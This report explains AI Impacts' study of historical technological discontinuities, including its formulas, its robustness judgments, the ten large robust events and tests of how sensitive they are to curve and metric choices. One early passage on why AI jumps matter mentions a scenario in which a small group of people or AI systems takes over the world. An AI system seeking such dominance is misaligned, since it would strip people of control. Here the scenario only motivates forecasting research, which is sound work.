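# AI Impacts' robust and non-robust discontinuities in technological progress

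## What AI Impacts was looking for and how it measured a jump

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. In late 2014 it began searching the history of technology for sudden jumps, in which one invention or achievement put some measure of progress far ahead of the past trend. It hoped they would help it judge how likely a sudden jump in AI is. The group calls these historical jumps discontinuities and measures them in years of progress at the old rate, so a 100-year discontinuity is an advance that arrived a century early. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher also judged it a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) reports as its main finding that ten events each produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric,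 meaning a quantity the researchers followed over time, such as the length of the longest bridge span. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities.

### Why a jump in AI would matter

Whether AI improves in small steps or large ones affects which evidence about it is useful. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, pointed out that if AI reaches human level through the continuation of existing processes, a forecaster can extrapolate from its current pace or watch how quickly automation replaces workers. If progress is abrupt and uneven, those indicators are much less informative. AI Impacts concluded that the more likely a jump is, the more sense it makes for its research to ask how to prepare for one or get warning of it, and the less to ask when present trends will reach human level.

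AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* connects jumps with two scenarios that worry people who think about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). One party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, or the world's fate might depend on a single deployment of a single system. Both arguably require a large discontinuity, so how much planning they deserve depends on how likely one is. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, allowed that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, but thought this less likely. Jumps could also leave societies less time to adapt. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, a magazine report on the project, contrasted a steady rise of AI,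 which societies could adjust to, with the sudden appearance of a very capable system.

Past jumps in technologies such as bridges and explosives are useful mainly because their frequency gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI is, which can then be revised with evidence specific to AI. The circumstances of past jumps also bear on the arguments for expecting one in AI. Grace listed several: single insights may greatly improve software, people can use a new algorithm without first building factories, intelligence may have simple ingredients, and AI may speed up its own improvement. If most historical jumps followed a great intellectual insight, the argument from insight would be more plausible. History is less informative about self-improvement, because technologies like bridges do not help design their successors.

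### The course of the project

AI Impacts published its first case study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, on December 31, 2014. Grace announced a list of cases in January 2015, and the main project page followed in February. At that point the group had two very large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and many suggestions that nobody had checked.

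That August, AI Impacts (2015) offered a bounty of roughly 50 to 500 dollars for each good example of discontinuous progress. Entrants had to supply a paragraph and sources, ideally with at least one series of figures over time. The group said it would pay more for jumps that were large, sharp and in broad categories of technology, and guessed that another example as good as nuclear weapons would earn about 500 dollars. The offer closed in November 2016.

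Over the following years, different people worked on different cases, and their methods varied. In 2019 the group tried to make the methods more consistent across the collection, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the practice as of December that year. The project's primary authors are Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. Grace (2020) summarized the results at length in *Discontinuous progress in history*, published that April, and called much of the data "at least somewhat unreliable" but expected the broad outlines to be correct.

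AI Impacts last updated the wiki version of the main page in March 2021. It still warned there that many minor errors probably remained, given how often it had been finding and correcting them.

### From a suggestion to a number of years

The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. Some came from the bounty, others from questions on Facebook and Quora, and a few from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. When AI Impacts wrote up its methods, it had not started or not finished investigating about fifty of them.

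A suggestion is usually an invention, and an invention can change many quantities. A better cotton gin (a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton) might raise the amount of cotton a worker gins in a day, lower the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or change the number of injured workers. The researchers therefore had to pick a metric. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, and avoided ones where a jump would be trivial, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Because they looked for jumps rather than taking a random sample, their results are limited in what they can show about how common jumps are.

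For the chosen metric, AI Impacts compiled record values, meaning the best figure they were confident had been reached by each date. If they knew only that the record in 1909 was between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015.

To compare each new record with past progress, the researchers chose the stretch of earlier records that seemed the best guide to the rate of progress at the time. They decided whether progress over that stretch looked linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year), and calculated the average rate between its first and last points. They then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

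In symbols, let the metric stand at $m_0$ in year $t_0$, where the chosen stretch begins, and at $m_1$ in year $t_1$, the last record before the possible jump. The new record is $m_2$ in year $t_2$. On a linear trend the discontinuity $D$ is

$$D = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{(m_1 - m_0)/(t_1 - t_0)} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

and on an exponential trend, logarithms take the place of differences:

$$D = \frac{\ln(m_2/m_1)}{\ln(m_1/m_0)/(t_1 - t_0)} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

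AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of less than ten years. It calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate, those of at least 100 years large, and both kinds substantial.

In AI Impacts' toy example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising linearly by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years, just short of what the group calls large.

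The George Washington Bridge in New York is a real example of a jump from a linear trend, taken from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. The record span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, an increase of 1,273 feet in 103 years, or about 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the new bridge raised the record to 3,501 feet. The extra 1,651 feet would have taken about 134 years at the old rate. Subtracting the two years since the previous record leaves a jump of about 132 years.

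For nuclear weapons, the researchers used an exponential trend for past progress. The metric is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of mass of a given explosive. Gunpowder, in the year 800, had a value of 0.5, and by 1942 the best explosive, hexanitrobenzene, had reached 1.85. The natural logarithm of 1.85/0.5 is about 1.31, and spreading that over 1,142 years gives growth of roughly 0.115% a year, or one doubling every six centuries. In 1945 the atomic bomb Fat Man had a value of about 4,500. The natural logarithm of 4,500/1.85 is about 7.80, equivalent to about 6,800 years of growth at the old rate, and subtracting the three years since 1942 makes almost no difference. AI Impacts rounds this to seven thousand years. If anything the figure is low, because the researchers counted the weight of the whole bomb but, for the older explosives,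 only the explosive itself.

### Choices that move the answer

The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the trend takes judgement. The researchers reconsidered that choice at every new record, though they seldom changed it.

The measured size of a discontinuity can depend greatly on the year the trend starts. When progress seemed to have sped up, the researchers usually began a new trend at the third fast point, because it took two jumps in a row to change their expectations. For example, the Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 each set a height record more than 300 years ahead of a trend that ran back to 1221. The researchers started the trend for later buildings in 1908, so when the Empire State Building beat the previous record by 62 metres in 1931, it counted as a discontinuity of only about 10 years. Against the old trend, the same 62 metres would have counted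 as at least 150 years.

Calculating the rate of progress as an average between two end points, instead of fitting a line through all the data, means that gaps in the middle don't affect the result. In the explosives study, the researchers left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, after checking that nothing before Fat Man beat hexanitrobenzene. The drawback is that the rate depends entirely on two numbers, one of which may be very old.

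AI Impacts assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly followed another shape, and did not generally look for better fits. Trends that did not curve upward were treated as linear. In ambiguous cases the researchers leaned towards the exponential, which is the cautious choice, at least for a rising metric. Given the same end points, the exponential formula never yields a bigger discontinuity than the linear one, because by the end of the period exponential growth adds more per year than the straight line does. For nuclear weapons, the exponential gives a discontinuity of 6,800 years, while a straight line through the same two points would give about 3.8 million years.

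AI Impacts used some records only to help establish the trend and did not count them as jumps. It did this when a record had fewer than two earlier points, and so no rate to compare with, when it suspected that earlier data were missing, or when the value was too ambiguous. It also sets aside the moment when a metric first rises from zero, because such a jump is not very informative. For example, the first scooter of a given brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters.

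When data were thin, AI Impacts sometimes used a related series. It had no long series for the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern of 1858, which was far bigger than any earlier ship, with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The largest ship in the world is always at least as big as the largest Royal Navy warship, and three years before the Great Eastern it was only about 4% bigger. The overall trend therefore could not have been rising much faster than the naval trend. Assuming the naval trend was exponential, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of it.

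The last term in the formulas subtracts elapsed years to account for stalls. If the toy metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800, the jump would equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the 100 years that had passed would give a discontinuity of zero, because the metric would only have caught up with its trend. The subtraction does not always cancel the jump. In AI Impacts' data, Lincoln Cathedral set the record for structure height in 1311, and the Washington Monument was the first to beat it, in 1884, by about nine metres. Records had risen so slowly since prehistory that nine metres equalled about 679 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the 573 years between the two records leaves 106, enough to make the monument a large discontinuity.

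## Deciding which jumps are robust

The size of a discontinuity is calculated from one best-guess extrapolation and doesn't show how much confidence that extrapolation deserves. AI Impacts therefore called a discontinuity robust only if a researcher also judged that the past trend was clear enough, and the new point far enough from it, to put the point well outside any plausible continuation of the trend. AI Impacts says this step is subjective, and Grace calls the verdicts "my judgment". The word "robust" can mislead because elsewhere it often describes a result that has survived a formal sensitivity test, and AI Impacts ran no such test to assign the label.

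Whether a jump is robust depends on both its size and the clarity of the earlier trend. If the trend is too noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent to support a firm expectation, many different lines fit the earlier records about equally well. AI Impacts argues that nobody should then be surprised when the next record misses one of those lines. Grace's rule is that the vaguer the trend, the bigger the jump must be to stand clearly outside it.

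Whether a jump is robust depends on both its size and how clear the earlier trend was. In 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. That was a discontinuity of only 19 years, but some 60 earlier records going back to 1903 left little doubt about the trend, and Grace judged it robust. Christopher Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of its trend but did not qualify, because the earlier records showed hardly any trend. The first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) also had no clear trend behind it, but it qualified because it was so much faster than anything before it that no reasonable line through the earlier records came close. The steamship Oregon set a transatlantic speed record in 1884 after a long run of closely spaced records, but its 10-year jump did not qualify because it was small enough to be noise.

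### How many jumps passed

AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities across its 38 trends, and Grace judged 20 of them robust. Of the 39 large discontinuities, 14 were robust (36%), compared with 6 of the 49 moderate ones (12%). We would expect a gap like this under Grace's rule, because a jump of several centuries can stand out from a fairly vague trend, while a jump of 20 years usually can't.

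The 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events, because one event can set records on several metrics. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, accounts for three of the 14 large robust discontinuities, because it was the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, and the tallest freestanding structure then standing. The Great Eastern accounts for two, one in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and one in displacement (the ship's weight). The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic also accounts for two, since it set records for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons. Seven other events account for one each, so the 14 came from ten events.

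Five more events produced moderate robust discontinuities, and the remaining 48 produced no robust discontinuity. Grace prefers to count events when giving a total, because anyone can inflate the number of discontinuities by adding nearly identical metrics. Counts by trend are more useful as fractions. For example, 12 of the 38 trends had at least one large robust discontinuity.

The ten events in the table come from AI Impacts' list of large robust cases.

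| Event | Date | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure (three versions) | about 9,000 |
| Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size (tonnage and displacement) | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
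| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Relative effectiveness of explosives | about 7,000 |
| First ICBM | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
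| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Grace would not have been surprised if a closer look at the data changed one or two entries on this list, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three.

The five moderate robust events are:

- HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled British warship of 1860, with a discontinuity of 77 years in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships and 59 in their displacement.
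- The Eiffel Tower of 1889, with 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure then standing.
- The Fairey Delta 2 of 1956, with its 19 years in airspeed.
- Pellets shot into space in 1957, with 35 years in altitude. The pellets kept moving away from Earth, so the researchers had to pick a moment at which to measure them, and used their distance after one day, 864,000 kilometres.
- The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, dated 2009, with 90 years in the height of the tallest building.

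### Two jumps from crossing a threshold

Grace offers the fullest explanation for the 1919 flight and the ICBM. In both cases, a newer technology had been improving for years without affecting the record because it could not yet cross the ocean. Once its range was long enough, it immediately overtook the old technology.

Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial speed title, and their record average speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or roughly 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, about ten years after the last record, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their average speed at 106 knots. At the liners' rate of improvement, the extra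 80 knots would have taken about 360 years.

Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, however, rather than suddenly becoming four times as fast. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. That estimate is generous to the aeroplane, since it compares its top speed with a ship's average over a whole voyage. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest useful crossing was about 1,600 miles, so none of the improvement in speed affected the transatlantic record until a single flight added all of it at once.

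The connection between range and speed was much tighter for the ICBM. Before 1957, the quickest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft, and the record was 288 knots. In August that year, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first ICBM. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates, with a fair amount of uncertainty, that the R-7 averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely around 10,000, which gives the discontinuity of about 500 years.

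The uncertainty hardly affects the verdict, because a slow ballistic missile could not have crossed the ocean at all. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight and follows the path of a thrown object, so its range depends on its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, needs a horizontal speed of

$$v_h = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

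to travel a distance $R$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing this comes to about 7,000 knots, some 24 times the previous record. To be less than a century ahead of the trend, the first ICBM would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots horizontally, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

A large jump was still not inevitable. If rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, aircraft might have reached missile speeds before any rocket crossed the ocean, and the record would have risen gradually. The jump required that rockets improve faster than aircraft and that they be able to cross the ocean only at a speed far above the existing record. Grace points out that an observer who had followed both trends could plausibly have forecast that the delivery record would leap when rockets became fast enough to reach another continent.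 Grace left the question of whether many discontinuities arise this way for later work.

### Why other jumps failed

Twenty-five of the 39 large discontinuities did not qualify as robust, including some of the biggest in the collection. Grace entered the judgments in the project's spreadsheet, where rejections usually come with a brief explanation.

AI Impacts classed the jump in speed on Columbus's second voyage as non-robust because the trend before it was too short, consisting of his first voyage and a single estimate for the year 999. His ships averaged 5.8 knots in 1493, against 3.3 on the first voyage the year before. AI Impacts doubted that technology had much to do with the gain. It suggests that crossing times varied, that the crew had learned from experience, and that the second expedition meant to reach the place where the first had arrived by accident. The voyage appears three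 times among the 88 discontinuities, since people, weapons and messages all travelled by ship. Another jump was non-robust for the same reason. In 1999 physicists slowed light in a medium far more than anyone had before, 37 years ahead of a trend that began only in 1962.

Old records can cover a long period and still be too sparse. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) estimates that the argon flash, an intense burst of light from a shock wave in argon gas, was about 1,000 years ahead of its trend in 1943. The earlier trend went back to 424 BC and averaged roughly 0.4% growth a year, but it contained just four records. Grace found the argon flash surprising, though not in relation to any clear trend. AI Impacts' data shows an even larger discontinuity, of 2,230 years, for the Chakzam Bridge in Tibet, which opened in 1430 with a span of 449 feet. The previous record was 236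 feet, but few bridges are known from the period, and one undiscovered bridge of intermediate length could shrink the jump considerably.

A big jump can also make the next one hard to assess. The Meidum Pyramid followed Djoser by about 40 years and raised the height record from 62.5 to 92 metres, a discontinuity of more than 1,000 years. Grace thought it was no longer clear by then how the trend should continue. Djoser was the first of five successive record-breaking pyramids that took the record to 146.5 metres in about a century, so the underlying change was arguably faster growth that began with Djoser. Grace gave a similar reason for rejecting Germany's V-2 rocket. It doubled the altitude record in 1942, a discontinuity of 120 years, but the previous record was set by the Paris Gun, which was itself a huge jump.

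The Eiffel Tower's jump in the all-time height trends did not count as robust because there had been so little earlier progress to compare it with. Since prehistory the record had risen by an average of about 1.4 centimetres a year. The tower added 131 metres, a discontinuity of about 9,400 years at that rate. The jumps from the Washington Monument, the Singer Building and the Metropolitan Life Tower did not count as robust for the same reason.

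The Eiffel Tower's discontinuity was robust, however, in the trend for the tallest freestanding structure standing at a given time. Damage to old church spires had lowered that record, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* shows new buildings raising it again from 147 metres in 1874 to 169 in 1884. At that rate of 2.2 metres a year, the 131 metres the tower added would have taken 54 years longer than the five that had passed since the previous record. Grace judged this smaller jump a clear departure from recent progress, but noted that four records were a slightly questionable basis for a trend. The tower is therefore one of the five moderate robust events, although its discontinuities in the other two trends were far larger.

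Surprising scientists did not make a discontinuity robust either. In 1986 a ceramic, LaBaCuO4, set a new temperature record for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and they had not expected a ceramic to reach that region. But the discovery was only 26 years ahead of the uneven trend in earlier records, and Grace did not count it as robust. The robust discontinuity came a year later, when YBa2Cu3O7 took the record above 90 kelvin.

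The data on the printing press were too coarse to establish a robust discontinuity. The researchers used estimates of how many books Western Europe had produced over the preceding century, at intervals of 50 or 100 years. The figure for 1500, the first after the press arrived, is 180 years ahead of the trend, but the same series has discontinuities of 162 years in 900, 135 in 1200 and 139 in 1550. Grace argues that a somewhat noisy series with one value per century will sometimes run a century ahead of the best-fitting curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* explains that the researchers would have preferred a measure closer to the technology itself, such as pages produced per worker per hour, but could not find the data. The press may well have caused a sharp jump on that measure, but the available figures can't show it.

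Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had the least trustworthy evidence. For *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, AI Impacts collected claims about how many pounds of cotton a worker could gin in a day, most of them second-hand or third-hand. It sorted the claims into credible and not credible, and warned that it could easily have misclassified some. The credible claims described improved copies of Whitney's gin, the best of which, from 1795, represented a discontinuity of 23 years. Whitney's original was somewhat worse but two years earlier, so AI Impacts estimated its discontinuity at 10 to 25 years. Two less famous gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seemed to represent a discontinuity of more than 1,000 years, but missing records could easily explain that, and AI Impacts left both out of its 88.

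### Trends with no substantial jump

A non-robust discontinuity is still large enough for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. In 18 of the 38 trends, the researchers found no jump of even ten years. These include three measures of particle accelerator performance: the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. Two others measure telecommunications: total transatlantic cable capacity from 1956 to 2018, and the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance it could carry it, from 1840 to 2015. The group also includes the project's two AI metrics, chess ratings and errors in image recognition.

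The evidence for these negative results varies a good deal. Annual figures for American deaths from syphilis show no substantial discontinuity from penicillin, and Grace notes that the steepest fall began slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. For seven other trends, mostly for lack of data, the researchers could do little more than ask whether one particular development was plausibly a jump. They found no discontinuities, but they would have missed some kinds of jump. For instance, they concluded that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for producing an explosion, based on cost estimates that Grace calls very uncertain.

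## Testing the label against other curves, metrics and data

AI Impacts uses "robust" in two senses, which give different results in its study of bridges. It measured eight discontinuities in the record span. Because the records don't closely follow a straight line or an exponential, AI Impacts also informally tried a few other straight-line trends. Five of the eight bridges were discontinuities every time, and AI Impacts describes these five as robust to slight changes in extrapolation. However, Grace judged only one of them, the George Washington Bridge, to be a clear departure from the trend, so it is the only bridge with a robust discontinuity in the project's main sense.

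The other four that passed the experiment were the Chakzam Bridge, the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 (403 years), the Niagara Clifton Bridge of 1869 (14 years) and Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge of 1998 (56 years). The Menai Suspension Bridge of 1826 was one of the three that failed, although its discontinuity of 146 years was larger than the George Washington Bridge's. None of the three is among the project's 88 discontinuities. The experiment therefore seems to have determined which bridges counted as discontinuities, and Grace judged which of them were robust.

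In a comment on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators described the project's last step as selecting jumps that were particularly large and "not highly sensitive to methodology". Grace did not test the whole list for this sensitivity when judging the jumps, but AI Impacts' data are detailed enough to try some tests.

### A hyperbola for ships

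The Great Eastern's discontinuity depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the ship 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 407 in displacement, assuming that the Royal Navy's largest warships were growing exponentially. But the naval records accelerate faster than an exponential, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits them well. If $T$ is tonnage, $t$ is the year, and $c$ and $d$ are constants, the curve is

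$$T = \left(\frac{1}{ct + d}\right)^{1/3} \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \frac{1}{T^3} = ct + d$$

As ships grow, $1/T^3$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. This date is the curve's asymptote, where the predicted tonnage is infinite. Doubling the tonnage divides $1/T^3$ by eight, so each doubling takes seven-eighths of the time remaining before the asymptote.

This hyperbola predicts infinite tonnage in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it. The Great Eastern's discontinuity in tonnage is about 11 years, and a ship a hundred times as big would have had almost the same figure. Its discontinuity in displacement is 13 years because the asymptote comes slightly later. Using a hyperbola also removes every discontinuity of more than ten years from the two naval trends, so HMS Warrior would drop off the list of moderate robust events.

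AI Impacts knows of no reason why ship size should follow a hyperbola, and thinks exponentials are much more common in technology. The trend also can't have continued for long, since by many measures nobody built a bigger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years. But a forecaster in 1857 wouldn't have known that, and might reasonably have expected ships to grow very quickly. Even so, the 11 years are a poor measure of how unusual the ship was, because no ship can be many years ahead of a curve that is about to reach infinity. Grace was unsure what to make of the timing, and wondered whether the ship's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, knew of the trend.

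### Exponentials in place of straight lines

For seven of the ten large robust events, AI Impacts assumed that past progress was linear. Its formulas also make it possible to calculate each jump from an exponential, keeping the same records and the same starting year. For the George Washington Bridge, whose discontinuity on a straight line is 132 years, the calculation is

$$D = \frac{\ln(3501/1850)}{\ln(1850/577)/103} - 2 \approx \frac{0.638}{0.0113} - 2 \approx 54$$

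The exponential figures in the table were calculated for this report from AI Impacts' data; the group did not report them. The other columns come from the project's spreadsheet, where the researchers weighted each curve and averaged the two results. The spreadsheet's figures for the telegraphs differ from the published ones by a few years.

| Event | Straight line (years) | Exponential (years) | Weight on exponential | Weighted average (years) |
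|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,083 | 203 | 35% | 1,425 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1,329 | 12 | 35% | 868 |
| First ICBM | 524 | 28 | 20% | 425 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | 101 | 35% | 264 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 60 | 48% | 147 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 | 33 | 35% | 103 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 54 | 40% | 101 |

Measured against an exponential trend, five of the seven discontinuities fall below a century, so only the first telegraph and the flight remain large, and the flight is barely over the threshold. All seven are still more than ten years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts had already compared the other three of the ten events (the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern and nuclear weapons) with exponentials. Nuclear weapons are the least sensitive to the choice of curve. AI Impacts still found a discontinuity of more than 3,000 years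 for them when it used a straight line, or an exponential that left out early gunpowder.

The spreadsheet weights the two curves by plausibility and takes its main figure from the one with the greater weight. All seven weights on the exponential are below 50%. The Paris Gun's is 48%, and a researcher who had chosen 52% would have reported a moderate jump of 60 years.

The exponential is hardest to believe for the second telegraph cable. Its trend runs from 11 knots in 1841 to 455 knots in 1858, which implies that messages became about 24% faster every year. But the record had risen only to 14 knots by 1856, and nearly all the rest of the increase came from the first cable. The 12-year figure therefore depends on counting one jump as normal growth. The straight line includes the same jump, so the 1,329-year figure isn't a clean comparison with earlier progress either.

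*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) argues against extrapolating here for a different reason. The first cable worked extremely badly, while the second performed about as well as a good telegraph cable of its time. Someone forecasting the second cable would have done better to ask how soon a normal cable could be made to work, or who would pay for the next attempt, than to extrapolate from the speed records.

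For superconductors, the early data favour the straight line that AI Impacts used. A line from the first record, 4.15 kelvin in about 1911, to the 23.2 kelvin reached in 1973 passes through 10 kelvin in 1930 and 13 in 1941. The actual records were about 9 and 16. An exponential between the same end points gives only 7 and 9.5. The choice of curve matters more clearly for the Fairey Delta 2, one of the moderate robust events. An exponential would cut its discontinuity from 19 years to about three, but AI Impacts gave that curve a weight of only 10%.

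The answer can also depend on whether one is describing the past or imagining how someone would have forecast it. Korzekwa notes that when the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic, it wasn't clear whether the speed of steamships had been rising linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the overall trend was linear. A historian can therefore justify the larger figure of 351 years for the flight, but a forecaster in 1919 might have extrapolated an exponential trend and been wrong by much less. AI Impacts focused on describing the past, partly to avoid guessing what a forecaster would have thought.

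All seven events remain above 100 years in the table's weighted averages, though the bridge and the superconductor barely do. These are arithmetic averages, so the larger figure has more influence. The spreadsheet also has geometric averages, which average the logarithms and give small figures more influence. The geometric averages are 254 years for the second telegraph, 92 for the bridge and 85 for the superconductor.

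The size of a discontinuity in years depends on how fast the metric had been growing, as well as on the size of the improvement. Between 1937 and 1945, the record speed for carrying weapons across the Atlantic grew by about 9% a year. At that rate it would have reached roughly 830 knots by 1957. The first ICBM travelled at about 10,000 knots, 12 times as fast. This put it only 28 years ahead of the exponential trend, because growth of about 9% a year produces a twelvefold increase in 28 years. The George Washington Bridge was less than twice as long as the exponential trend for bridge spans predicted, but it was 54 years ahead because spans had been growing by only about 1.1% a year.

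Switching to a logarithmic measure can also make a jump larger. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study, Sempere examined the record time for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend if each day saved counts equally, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. Sempere found the logarithmic measure more natural for these data, and pointed out that a linear trend would eventually predict negative travel times.

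### Other ways to measure the same event

Nuclear weapons show how much the metric can matter. They were about seven thousand years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were any improvement in energy per dollar. It estimated that each additional Fat Man plutonium bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent at 20,000 tons per bomb. Dividing the cost of the whole wartime programme among the nine bombs built by 1946 gives about $111,000 per ton.

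Conventional explosives seem to have been cheaper. At 1920 prices, also converted to 2014 dollars, TNT cost about 10,400 dollars a ton, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same explosion cost about 5,600. The comparison is rough because the nuclear estimate rests partly on an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral what the bomb had cost, while the conventional figures cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. There was also no long price series from which to calculate a discontinuity. AI Impacts considered cost important because some theories of continuous progress predict steady improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy per kilogram.

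The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a very large advance in speed for short messages but perhaps no advance for long ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while a record-breaking steamship needed about nine days to cross the ocean. Grace calculates that the ship would have been faster for messages of more than roughly 1,400 words.

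Changing the definition of a height record can create discontinuities as well as shrink them. When AI Impacts counted only structures still standing, the Eiffel Tower's discontinuity fell from about 9,400 years to 54, and the Washington Monument's disappeared. But on that metric AI Impacts also found large discontinuities from three churches that never set all-time records: Beauvais Cathedral in 1569, St Nikolai in 1874 and Rouen Cathedral in 1876.

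The Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings but only 32 to 35 years ahead of the trends for freestanding structures. Part of the reason is that the calculation subtracts the years since the previous record, which was five years for buildings (set in 2004) and 34 years for freestanding structures (set in 1975).

The HMS Warrior discontinuity held up better when AI Impacts changed the metric. The old tonnage formula used a ship's length and width, and steamships had different proportions from sailing ships, so the formula might have produced the jump. AI Impacts checked displacement, which measures weight, and still found a discontinuity of 59 years, compared with 77 years in tonnage. They also looked briefly for ships in other navies that would remove the jump, and found none.

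### Doubtful records and different judges

The Pyramid of Djoser is the weakest of the ten robust discontinuities, judging by Grace's notes. The spreadsheet marks it as a clear divergence from the trend, but not as intuitively a clear, impressive jump from an ongoing trend, because the data are "old, sparse". The other nine are marked yes on that second question. The earlier trend consists of a 5-metre structure from about 10,000 BC and a 13-metre one from about 4000 BC.

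Grace also had doubts about the second of those heights, which belongs to the Anu Ziggurat, a platform in Mesopotamia. It supported a temple that looks about as tall as the platform itself. Grace did not think this changed whether Djoser was a big discontinuity. If the earlier record was 26 metres instead of 13, the jump shrinks from about 8,500 years to about 1,800, which is still large. A missing structure nearly as tall as the pyramid would shrink it more, and the data can't rule one out.

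Sempere's study of the Great Eastern put the ship 41 years ahead of its time, far less than AI Impacts' figure of 400 years. Sempere measured length, and no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's 211 metres until 1899. Much of the difference comes from the metric and the method. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors but about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, because a ship that grows in length usually grows in width and depth too. Sempere also counted the years until another ship caught up, whereas AI Impacts extrapolated from earlier ships. The 41-year lead is evidence that the ship was far ahead of its time, but it is not a direct check on AI Impacts' figure.

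Sempere also thought Grace's standard too strict, arguing in *A prior for technological discontinuities* that requiring a jump to be robust excludes many that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. Sempere's example was the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe. Grace had also found a sharp fall then, but it looked less unusual because prices had fallen by a similar amount earlier, apparently because paper replaced parchment. The two positions are compatible, since a jump can be real even if the surviving records don't show a clear departure from a trend.

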